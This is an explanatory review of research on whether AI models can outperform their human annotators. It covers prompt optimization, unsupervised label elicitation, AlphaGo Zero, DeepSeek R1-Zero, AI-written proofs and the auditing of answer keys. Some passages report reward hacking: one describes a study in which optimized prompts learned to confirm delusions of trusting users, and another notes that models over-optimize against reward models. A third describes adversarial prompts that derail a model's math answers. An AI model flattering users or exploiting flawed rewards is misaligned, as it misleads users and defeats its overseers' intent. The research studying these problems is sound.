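|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
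| Delegating work without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Other mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

The optimized prompts outperformed reinforcement learning on five of the six tasks, using between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning. The gains were largest on document search, where a sentence of good advice can help a lot. Reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, where advice is probably less useful than practice. Other projects use hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the study doesn't show what training that long would achieve.

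These tests also don't show that GEPA writes better instructions than an expert, because the starting prompts were basic. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. The task was to correct grammar with as few changes as possible, and the researchers' own prompt already included examples and a taxonomy of errors. Optimizing it for the same Qwen model raised the score from 50.7 to 52.3. The large gains in GEPA may therefore be partly due to how little guidance the original prompts contained.

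In *MAC*, Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) learn a list of rules from labels, which is closer to imitative generalization. The task is to mark private information in documents. One learned rule for legal cases is to mark the specific dates of personal events, such as births, but not vague references such as "on a day in June". Language models propose, edit and delete rules one at a time, and the method keeps a change if it improves the match with the correct labels.

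Thareja and colleagues measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a method finds most of the private phrases and marks few others. With a 3-billion-parameter model and legal documents, learned rules scored 36.0, reinforcement learning 39.7 and supervised fine-tuning 56.6. Another version of the learned-rules method reached 59.0, but for that version they also fine-tuned the models that write and apply the rules, using a larger model's work on medical and financial documents. They describe their method as comparable to fine-tuning without changing any parameters, but these figures don't support that. They didn't test rules written by people.

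Their results also provide some evidence that text fails to convey certain skills. The medical documents contained 49 types of private information, and a 14-billion-parameter model that had only the learned rules scored 16.3. Adding the five most similar training examples to its prompt raised the score to 49.6, and five random examples helped nearly as much. A few examples evidently showed the model a great deal that the rules had left out. But each test used only 16 documents, and the same rules-only method scored 26.7 in another comparison, so the exact figures are unreliable.

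Developers can combine written instructions with training. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) revises the prompt with GEPA at intervals during reinforcement learning. On a difficult set of claims to check, this reached 22.9% accuracy, compared with 18.7% when the researchers optimized the prompt once and then trained the model. Optimizing the initial prompt further didn't help. When they gave the trained model a prompt optimized for its untrained version, its accuracy fell from 21.2% to 17.9%, which suggests that the model and its instructions had adapted to each other.

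### When a model and a person read the same words differently

Such adaptation matters because a person is supposed to be able to check the instructions. If a prompt works with only one model, its effect must depend on something besides what it means to a human reader. The evidence on whether optimized prompts work with other models is mixed. Prompts that GEPA optimized for the Qwen model raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. In the grammar study, however, a prompt optimized for Google's Gemini cut the Qwen model's score from 50.7 to 23.6.

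Agrawal and colleagues found a more extreme case when they used GEPA to search for harmful prompts. The prompts had to describe the task correctly but could include irrelevant information. One mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. It reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. A person who read this prompt would find it odd but harmless.

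In Barnes's scheme, people apply the instructions, so facts about honey would make no difference. Once a model applies the instructions, a person's opinion of the text is weaker evidence of its effect.

### Biases that a developer can delete

Readable instructions can still help a model outperform its annotators, because developers can find and remove the annotators' biases. If annotators reward flattery, a reward model learns to reward it too, without anyone seeing it. An optimizer that writes instructions has to include something like "agree with the user", and a developer can delete that line while keeping the useful ones.

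*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) tested this with three deliberately flawed rewards. One favored confirming the delusions of users who had trusted AI advice in the past, but not those of users who had checked it. The prompt GEPA produced described the whole procedure, including how to recognize each type of user from records of earlier conversations. Models trained by reinforcement learning rarely mentioned in their reasoning whether the user trusted AI advice, even when that determined what they did. After a language model removed the objectionable instructions from the optimized prompts, models given the edited prompts exploited the rewards less and generally did better at the real task.

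The method has gaps. In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. Some edited prompts still contained phrases that indirectly encouraged the bad behavior. A habit the model already had before optimization might never appear in the prompt, because the model would show it without being instructed to. The flawed rewards were also artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how many of real annotators' biases would appear in readable form.

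A commenter on the post saw strong similarities to imitative generalization and knew of no empirical work on that proposal. The newer experiments leave out its most distinctive parts. GEPA and MAC select instructions by how well they score, without asking people how plausible they are, so nothing in the search would favor the wolf-like dog over the white pixels. Deleting bad instructions afterward helps only if someone recognizes them as bad. Models apply the instructions rather than people. The main tests use new examples of the same kind as the training data, where the white-pixel rule would work well. None of these experiments includes a network with notes on its parts.

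The text version would not be hard to test on a small scale. Researchers could give people candidate guides to unfamiliar breeds, record which ones they find plausible, and have them use the best one to label huskies on grass. If a model that imitated those labels did no better on new photographs than a network trained only on the snow pictures, the human prior would have added nothing.

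## Do models do better when human annotations are replaced altogether?

If annotators' mistakes hold a model back, replacing their annotations should improve it. Replacing them won't help if the model lacks a skill or has no way to learn what people want. Researchers have tried two kinds of replacement. In one, a model labels the data itself, choosing labels that are consistent with each other. In the other, a computer checks the outcome of each attempt, such as who won a game or whether a program passes its tests.

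### Labels that fit together

In Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a base model labels a dataset without seeing any human labels, and developers then fine-tune the model on the labels it chose. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which they revised in January 2026. They give every possible set of labels a score:

score = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

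The first term, mutual predictability, is a sum over every example xᵢ and its label yᵢ. It is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that all the labels follow one rule the model recognizes. The second term, logical consistency, penalizes contradictions that take no expertise to spot, such as marking two different answers to the same math problem as correct. It is needed because a dataset in which every label is "true" is also very predictable. The constant α, usually 50, balances the two terms.

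Take two claims, adapted from an example in the study: that honesty is more harmless than lying, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. With invented probabilities, the first term (before multiplying by α) might look like this:

| Honesty claim | Code claim | Probability of each label, given the other | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 90% and 90% | −0.2 |
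| False | False | 60% and 60% | −1.0 |
| True | False | 40% and 10% | −3.2 |
| False | True | 10% and 40% | −3.2 |

The second row reverses every label in the first and is also consistent. It scores lower only because pretraining has made the ordinary meaning of "harmless" more probable than its opposite. That preference serves as Mindermann and Armstrong's normative assumption, which a learner needs to rule out reversed goals. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) adds that, with many loosely related examples, mutual predictability is close to a simpler measure, for which the model predicts each label only from those before it.

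An older method, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses consistency but not mutual predictability. It looks in a model's internal activations for a direction along which a claim and its denial fall at opposite ends, and researchers still have to work out which end means "true". Even using whichever end scored higher, the method reached 67% on math solutions and 63% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 77% and 91% for ICM.

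No computer could try every labeling of thousands of examples, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give about eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates, using whichever consistent labels score highest.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, keep the change anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

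With the study's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Keeping some of these changes early on helps the search escape a poor set of labels. The search can also return to earlier examples, so it can correct its first random guesses.

### How the self-made labels compare

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on ICM's labels, on each dataset's standard labels and on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting models on new examples.

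| Task | Standard labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The standard labels were ground truth for every task except Alpaca, where a single crowd worker had labeled each example. ICM therefore roughly matched correct labels on three tasks and beat crowd labels on the fourth. The "correct" answer on Alpaca was the majority verdict of four people, so the model came closer to a human panel than it would have if trained on individual workers' labels, but it did not surpass the panel.

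The blog task is the clearest case of a model outperforming people. Five annotators were right 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model. Most of the model's skill must have come from pretraining, since ICM's labels add no outside information. However, the annotators were not specialists in this unusual task, and the researchers chose it because they expected models to be much better at it than people.

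How much wrong labels hurt these models depends on which labels are wrong. Wen and colleagues made sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's, but with errors placed at random. Models given these labels did much worse. ICM's errors probably do less damage because they fit how the model already represents the task.

The researchers also trained a chat assistant from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. The only description of the goal was the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They used a faster variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant against the reward model. They trained a second assistant the same way on production-quality human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat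 and safety and worse on math and code. The Claude 4 Opus reward model judged both, so the result doesn't show which assistant people would have preferred.

On a standard test, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels. The model trained on human labels was right 66% of the time on two difficult parts of the test, where most reward models did little better than chance. With a weaker base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM's labels worked slightly better than human labels. The stronger model thus gained more from good human labels, which is the opposite of what one would expect if annotators' errors were already its main limit. When human labels were scarce, ICM did better even with Sonnet, as 5,000 pairs labeled by ICM were more useful than 512 labeled by people.

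Annotations can also give a model information it can't get any other way. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and told the model only to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. A few labels from that person could have revealed the preference. The same team writes in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the 2025 version, that people still have to supply something like a task description or a list of principles. People also choose the examples, write the consistency rules and check that the model has understood the task as intended.

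### Simpler methods do nearly as well

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested several components of ICM separately in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026). On Alpaca, putting one example with a random label in the prompt worked almost as well as several examples with correct labels, so the example must have helped mainly by showing the model what kind of answer to give. On GSM8K, the model scored about 61% with random labels and 68% with correct ones. To close much of that gap, the researchers had the model label some examples, put those labels in the prompt and let it label again, which they call bootstrapping. Fine-tuning on the model's unaided guesses, with contradictions removed, nearly matched fine-tuning on correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA.

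Shrivastava and colleagues also found reasons to doubt some of the original figures. The prompts in the ICM study ended with a stray space, which makes a Llama model more likely to predict a number next and may have lowered its scores. On the blog task, they measured about 75% for the unaided base model instead of 65%, so ICM had less hidden skill to bring out than the original study suggested. TruthfulQA may also have given away some of its answers. For example, one question is about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the consistency rule forces several proposed cities to be all right or all wrong. If one is obviously wrong, the model can correctly mark the others wrong without assessing them.

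Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on two datasets. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had covered all 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy peaked near 65% and gradually fell to 60%. The original researchers confirmed that the team's settings matched their own, and others told the team of similar trouble. A developer without correct labels would not know when to stop the search.

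Correct labels and the simple methods differed only on larger datasets. With over ten times as many training examples for GSM8K and Alpaca, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten points. The simple methods gained less, mostly nothing, and some runs fell almost to chance. The study did not test ICM at that size. The reason may be that a small training set only has to bring out what the model already knows, which its own labels can do, while a large set of correct labels can also teach it something new.

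### What a few human labels can add

A model's own labels should be least useful when it learned little about the people concerned in pretraining. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to label survey questions as people in a particular country or political party would answer them, and put those labels in a Llama model's prompt. The model predicted the national majority's answer to new questions 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the prompt contained real survey answers. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. When the researchers made the labels less coherent but kept their accuracy the same, both scores fell by about eight points.

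ICM did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria. The researchers then ran it four times on different parts of the data, each time supplying the real answer to the question the model was least certain about. Those four human labels raised accuracy on new Nigerian questions by more than 30 points, to 70%. When the four labeled questions were chosen at random, accuracy was 42%. These results come from a single random seed, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but they suggest that annotators contribute most when developers ask them what the model cannot infer.

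Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei report in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) that ICM has also matched or beaten human labels on moral judgments. On a large collection of everyday judgments, every model they tested agreed with the answer key, which came from crowd workers, on at least 81% of the examples. The models had therefore learned to predict the crowd's moral opinions without seeing the labels, but this doesn't show that they judge better than the crowd.

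### When another pattern stands out more than truth

A set of labels can be coherent without being true. If the labels sorted statements by political party instead of accuracy, a model could predict each one from the others just as well. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets with this problem. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it takes much less compute and produces similarly accurate labels. They also tested methods that look for truth in a model's activations, including one trained on correct labels for an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers.

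In the first trap, each math problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation on one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than two, presumably because those features stand out less to the model than someone's agreement.

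When the researchers asked whether unmodified statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were factually correct, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The exception combined many directions from the model's activations. But it failed on a dataset of news comments, where most methods picked out toxic comments even when the prompt asked for sexually explicit ones.

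Unbalanced data caused a different problem. Two methods that search activations without labels did much worse when all the math solutions used for training were correct than when only half were. When all the solutions were wrong, the methods unexpectedly did as well as with the even mix, or better. A developer who doesn't know the correct labels can't tell how balanced the data is, or therefore which result to expect.

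The last test mixed math solutions with political opinions, which have no factual answer. A good method would be confident about the math and unsure about the politics. Every method that had no correct labels for these questions was too confident about the politics. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the team's own summary, bootstrapping marked every politically liberal answer as correct, though nobody had taught it to. It had treated a pattern in the model's view of politics as fact, much as a model can learn a bias that its annotators share.

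Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining several predictors, or adding correct labels for an easy task, would solve these problems. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Removing annotators therefore eliminates their errors but leaves no reliable way to correct the model's.

### AlphaGo Zero

Checking outcomes supplies that correction from outside the model. In the board game Go, the rules determine who won, however unusual the winner's moves were. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing itself. One version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a later version trained without any human games.

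AlphaGo Zero has a single network that takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move in training, a search explores 1,600 lines of play, favoring moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good positions and moves that have rarely been tried. The search then gives each move a new probability, which is higher the more often it explored that move. For example, if the network gives a move 10%, but the move leads to strong positions and the search explores it in 800 of the 1,600 lines, the new probability is 50%.

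Training minimizes two errors, apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large:

loss = (actual result − predicted result)² + cross-entropy between the search's move probabilities and the network's

The second error is the same measure used to train a language model to copy annotators. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search, which plays better than the network alone. Once the network has partly caught up with the search, the next search starts from better guesses and plays better too. The proof that a perfect copy cannot beat its source still holds within each round, but the source improves from one round to the next.

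AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred variations that were new to them. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners.

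Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture to predict moves from human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. This is what we would expect if imitating people caps a model's performance.

A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but was first trained on human games. This match is weaker evidence that training on human games does harm, because Master also used hand-designed features. Silver and Hassabis (2017) nevertheless write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program is stronger because it is no longer "constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

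People still supplied the rules, the scoring system, and the knowledge that the board is a grid and that rotating or reflecting it does not change the game. They also designed the network and the search. The rules were the most valuable contribution because they let a computer play millions of games and determine who won each one. Someone who asks for a poem about the chemical elements cannot supply comparable rules for judging it.

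### Reasoning without worked examples

Math problems with known answers come closer to Go. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek used such problems to train a language model called R1-Zero. They skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. They prompted the model to reason before answering but didn't specify how. A program then compared the final answer with a reference answer, or ran the model's code on tests. They avoided learned reward models for these tasks because a model trained for a long time against a reward model tends to exploit its mistakes.

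The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question 16 times and compares the attempts with one another:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so right answers get an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones get −0.58. Training makes the reasoning in the right answers more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

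On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking its most common answer from several attempts raised that to 86.7%. Both scores are far above the average human competitor's, but this doesn't show how the model compares with the best competitors. The model's answers also grew much longer. It increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although no annotator had shown it how.

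Guo and colleagues argue that human examples of reasoning would have restricted this exploration. People's written solutions often leave out the steps where they reconsider or check something, and a model that copies them may never try a better method that people don't use. DeepSeek's public model, R1, provides a partial test of this argument. To develop it, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. R1-Zero had produced the solutions, and people and another model had rewritten them. DeepSeek then trained the model in several further rounds.

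| Test | R1-Zero | After the conversational examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Following precise instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended user requests (ArenaHard) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 92.3 |

R1 still became good at math after training on the human-style examples, but R1-Zero stayed ahead on two of the three technical tests. This evidence is only suggestive, because DeepSeek attributes the low scores in the middle column to the small number of examples, and the final model also had to learn many other things. The same column shows how much a model can learn by imitation. A few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from around 16% to 59%, although another model had to discover the reasoning in those examples first.

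R1-Zero needed people to write its problems and supply reference answers or tests. DeepSeek lists 26,000 math problems and 17,000 programming problems among its training data, along with science and logic questions. The last stage of training involved no annotators, but the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including human examples of reasoning.

DeepSeek still needed another source of judgment for tasks that no program can check. R1-Zero was poor at general writing and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek used reward models to train R1 on open-ended requests, but limited training on preferences to the last 400 steps because more of it led to over-optimization. Another DeepSeek model, rather than annotators, supplied the helpfulness preferences, but DeepSeek says it relied on human annotation to create training examples for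 tasks that had no reliable reward.

### Does the training add ability or draw it out?

R1-Zero's AIME score rose by 62 points, but the base model might already have been able to solve most of those problems occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems:

| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
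|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the base model can solve more problems with many. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. Standard training on checkable answers often improved accuracy on the first attempt but did not expand the set of problems a model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes shrank it. On this view, the training mostly makes good solutions more frequent and somewhat reduces the variety of solutions.

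The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. As with training on human judgments, no reward can raise a probability that starts at zero, and the model can also lose rare answers that never appear in its attempts. Language models give almost any string of words some tiny probability, so starting at zero hardly limits them. The practical limit is that a problem the model never solves in training gives it no signal, as with the question that all 16 attempts got wrong.

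The same survey cites evidence on the other side. A method called ProRL kept expanding what a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but plateaued on others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that training on problems in a suitable order can take a model beyond what its base model could do. It tests this by checking whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model never solved, given the same large number of attempts.

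An example shows how a curriculum could work. Suppose a hard problem requires five steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts, so training on it alone would almost never earn a reward. If the model practices each step on easier problems until it succeeds 90% of the time, it will solve the hard problem 59% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but the complete solution is new for practical purposes. The two sides may therefore both be right, one about the steps and the other about whole solutions.

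Large values of k also overstate the base model's ability when a test checks only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. A correct answer reached by luck is not evidence of an ability that training could draw out.

The survey concludes that apparently conflicting results often reflect how well the base model already suited the task. It also warns that some gains come from shortcuts and that reasoning learned this way helps much less with general questions than with checkable ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still described it as debated whether the base model limits what this training can achieve. Neither side of that debate thinks the people who wrote the problems set the limit.

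### Proofs that nobody had written

An annotator cannot demonstrate a proof that nobody has found. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is extremely hard to improve even slightly on the standard approximate solutions. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that in November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s.

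These were not isolated successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, so the models did more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

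DeepSeek had left proofs out of its training data because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. The proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP avoid this problem because they come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step mechanically. A proof that passes is correct even if no annotator could have written it or judged it unaided.

These results are strong evidence that annotators' skill does not limit a model on problems where a computer can check the answer. They do less to settle the dispute over training, because a finished proof doesn't show how much of it came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or making a very large number of attempts. They do rule out the idea that models can only repeat arguments people have written down.

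People still posed the conjectures and wrote the mathematics from which the models learned. Someone also has to translate each conjecture into Lean, or check the translation, because if a definition is slightly wrong, Lean will accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

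## How can anyone tell that a model has outperformed its annotators?

A test score normally measures how often a model's answers match an answer key, and people write most of the keys. When the model and the key disagree, the model loses the point even if the key is wrong. If annotators write a key for 1,000 two-option questions and get 100 wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%.

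| Model | Really correct | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 90% |
| Makes mistakes on 5% of questions, unrelated to the key's | 95% | 86% |
| Repeats all the key's mistakes and adds 2% of its own | 88% | 98% |

The least accurate model gets the highest score on this test. A model can score above 90% only by matching some of the wrong answers, so any score above that is evidence of copying.

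Similarly, the answer key for *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, included an incorrect speed from a published paper. Twelve models gave the correct speed and scored 49.82%, while the two that gave the incorrect speed scored 100%.

### Agreement between annotators is not a ceiling

A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with one another, though researchers have often assumed it can't. Suppose two annotators are each right on 80% of two-option questions and make independent errors. They agree when both are right (64% of the time) or both are wrong (4%), for a total of 68%. A perfect model agrees with each of them 80% of the time.

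Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated annotators whose answers were partly random. Each example was a number x, and an annotator labeled it "yes" with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Two annotators each labeled half of the 1,000 training examples, and both labeled the same 100 test examples. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.16 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. A simple statistical model trained on their labels agreed with them more, scoring 0.35 on average, because it always gave the more likely label and so added no randomness.

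The researchers then tried 54 combinations of conditions, and in 46 the model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. In the other eight, the annotators used information the model did not have, and in seven of those the researchers had also made the model's answers random. The model's advantage increased when the annotators had different standards. If one is strict and the other lenient, the model learns a standard in between, which is closer to each of theirs than theirs are to each other.

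Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems that had exceeded annotators' agreement by 2017. They argue that belief in a ceiling has wasted effort. For example, one team paid for a new set of word-similarity judgments partly because models had already reached the supposed ceiling on the older sets.

Exceeding the agreement rate does not prove that a model is more accurate, though. A model that has learned a bias both annotators share will also agree with them often.

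### Comparing accuracy without an answer key

Agreement rates can still provide evidence about accuracy when nobody knows the correct answers. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) uses them to calculate the highest accuracy the average annotator could have and the lowest the model could have. If the model's lowest possible accuracy is above the average annotator's highest, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

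For the annotators, they assume that one is at least as likely to be right when another is right. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least that often. Averaging over all pairs gives

average annotator's accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between annotators)

The strict version of this limit also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with herself, which raises it. Xu and colleagues mostly leave out these self-comparisons, which makes the limit tighter but only approximate when there are few annotators.

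For the model, they use its agreement with the annotators' pooled answer, such as a majority vote. They assume that when the vote is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to give that same wrong one. It follows that

model's accuracy ≥ model's agreement with the vote

Annotators A, B and C from the earlier example are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. Their agreement rates average 57.3%, and the square root of that is 75.7%, which is above their true average accuracy of 70%. A perfect model agrees with their vote whenever the vote is right, which is 78.8% of the time, so it passes the test. It would fail the strict version, which sets the limit at 84.6%. A model that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the vote's, agrees with the vote on only 73.0% of questions. It fails even though it is 20 points more accurate than the average annotator, so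 failing this test is weak evidence that a model hasn't outperformed its annotators.

Xu and colleagues applied the test to published results for language models from 2020 and earlier. They also calculated how confident one could be in each result, given the number of test questions.

| Task | Most the average annotator could score | Least the best model could score | Confidence that the model is better |
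|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 87.9% | 91.9% | 99.99% |
| Is a text positive or negative? (SST-2) | 93.9% | 97.1% | 62% |
| How positive is it, on five levels? (SST-5) | 66.0% | 59.1% | None |

The sentence task had 10,000 test questions and the positive-or-negative task only 1,821, which helps explain the difference in confidence.

The method does not require annotators to make independent errors, but shared errors affect its two bounds differently. Annotators who make the same mistakes agree more often, which raises the upper bound on their accuracy. This makes the test harder to pass, so it does not wrongly favor the model. But if the model makes those mistakes too, its agreement with the annotators' vote can exceed its accuracy, and that agreement is no longer a valid lower bound.

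Suppose one question in five has a popular wrong answer. Each annotator independently gives that answer 80% of the time and gets every other question right, for an accuracy of 84%. Any two annotators agree on 93.6% of questions, so the limit is 96.7%. A model that always gives the popular answer is right only 80% of the time, but it agrees with a vote of three annotators on 97.9% of questions. It would therefore pass the test as better than the average annotator, even though it is less accurate.

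Xu and colleagues found that both of their assumptions held on pictures of colored shapes, where annotators had to identify the most common color or shape. The assumptions may not hold for language models, which are trained on a lot of text about people's misconceptions and so are more likely to share them than an image model that counts triangles. The researchers recommend collecting some correct answers to check the assumptions on each new task. Even if the assumptions hold, the test compares the model only with the average annotator, so a model that passes could still be less accurate than the best annotator or the vote.

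### Having experts repair the key

Better-qualified people can check the answer key. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers audited six physics benchmarks in their own subfields. Of the 308 errors they identified, 194 were in the benchmarks' questions or reference answers, 95 were in the grading and 19 were the model's. In one case, the automatic grader gave the model no credit for answering that the tension in a rope was P/(3√6), although this equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

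The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored on the three benchmarks whose questions experts had written.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The model's score on HLE-Physics rose partly because the auditors removed flawed questions. They also reviewed only questions where the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts. This review could find errors in the answer key that had lowered the model's score, but not errors that had raised it because the model gave the same wrong answer.

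*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image labels, shows how much labeling errors can affect a model's score. When researchers accepted corrected labels as well as the original ones, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When they stopped accepting the wrong original labels, the model gained credit for 26% of its errors but lost credit for 13% of its successes, where it had matched labels for things that weren't in the picture. Those changes nearly cancel out, with about ten points gained and eight lost.

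CMT-Benchmark provides a fairer comparison. Experts reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one, and the grading method stayed the same. Ansari and colleagues also report many cases across the other benchmarks where the model was right and the reference answer was wrong. These cases are direct evidence that a model can outperform the people who wrote an answer key, even when those people are specialists. But those people were not necessarily the ones who trained the model, and other specialists could still work out the right answer when they looked again, so the model beat the experts' first attempt rather than the best they could do.

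Mistakes are common even in carefully written answer keys. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update to a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians had written and vetted. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

Expert time is the main constraint on such repairs. Ansari and colleagues could review only 56 of CritPt's 70 challenges because they lacked specialists for the rest. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses statistics to decide which questions to check. Item response theory estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If strong models miss a question that weak ones get right, the answer key may be wrong. Of the questions this method flagged, 81% had a wrong label or no clear answer, compared with 3% of the others.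 The method is less likely to find errors in the key that strong models also make.

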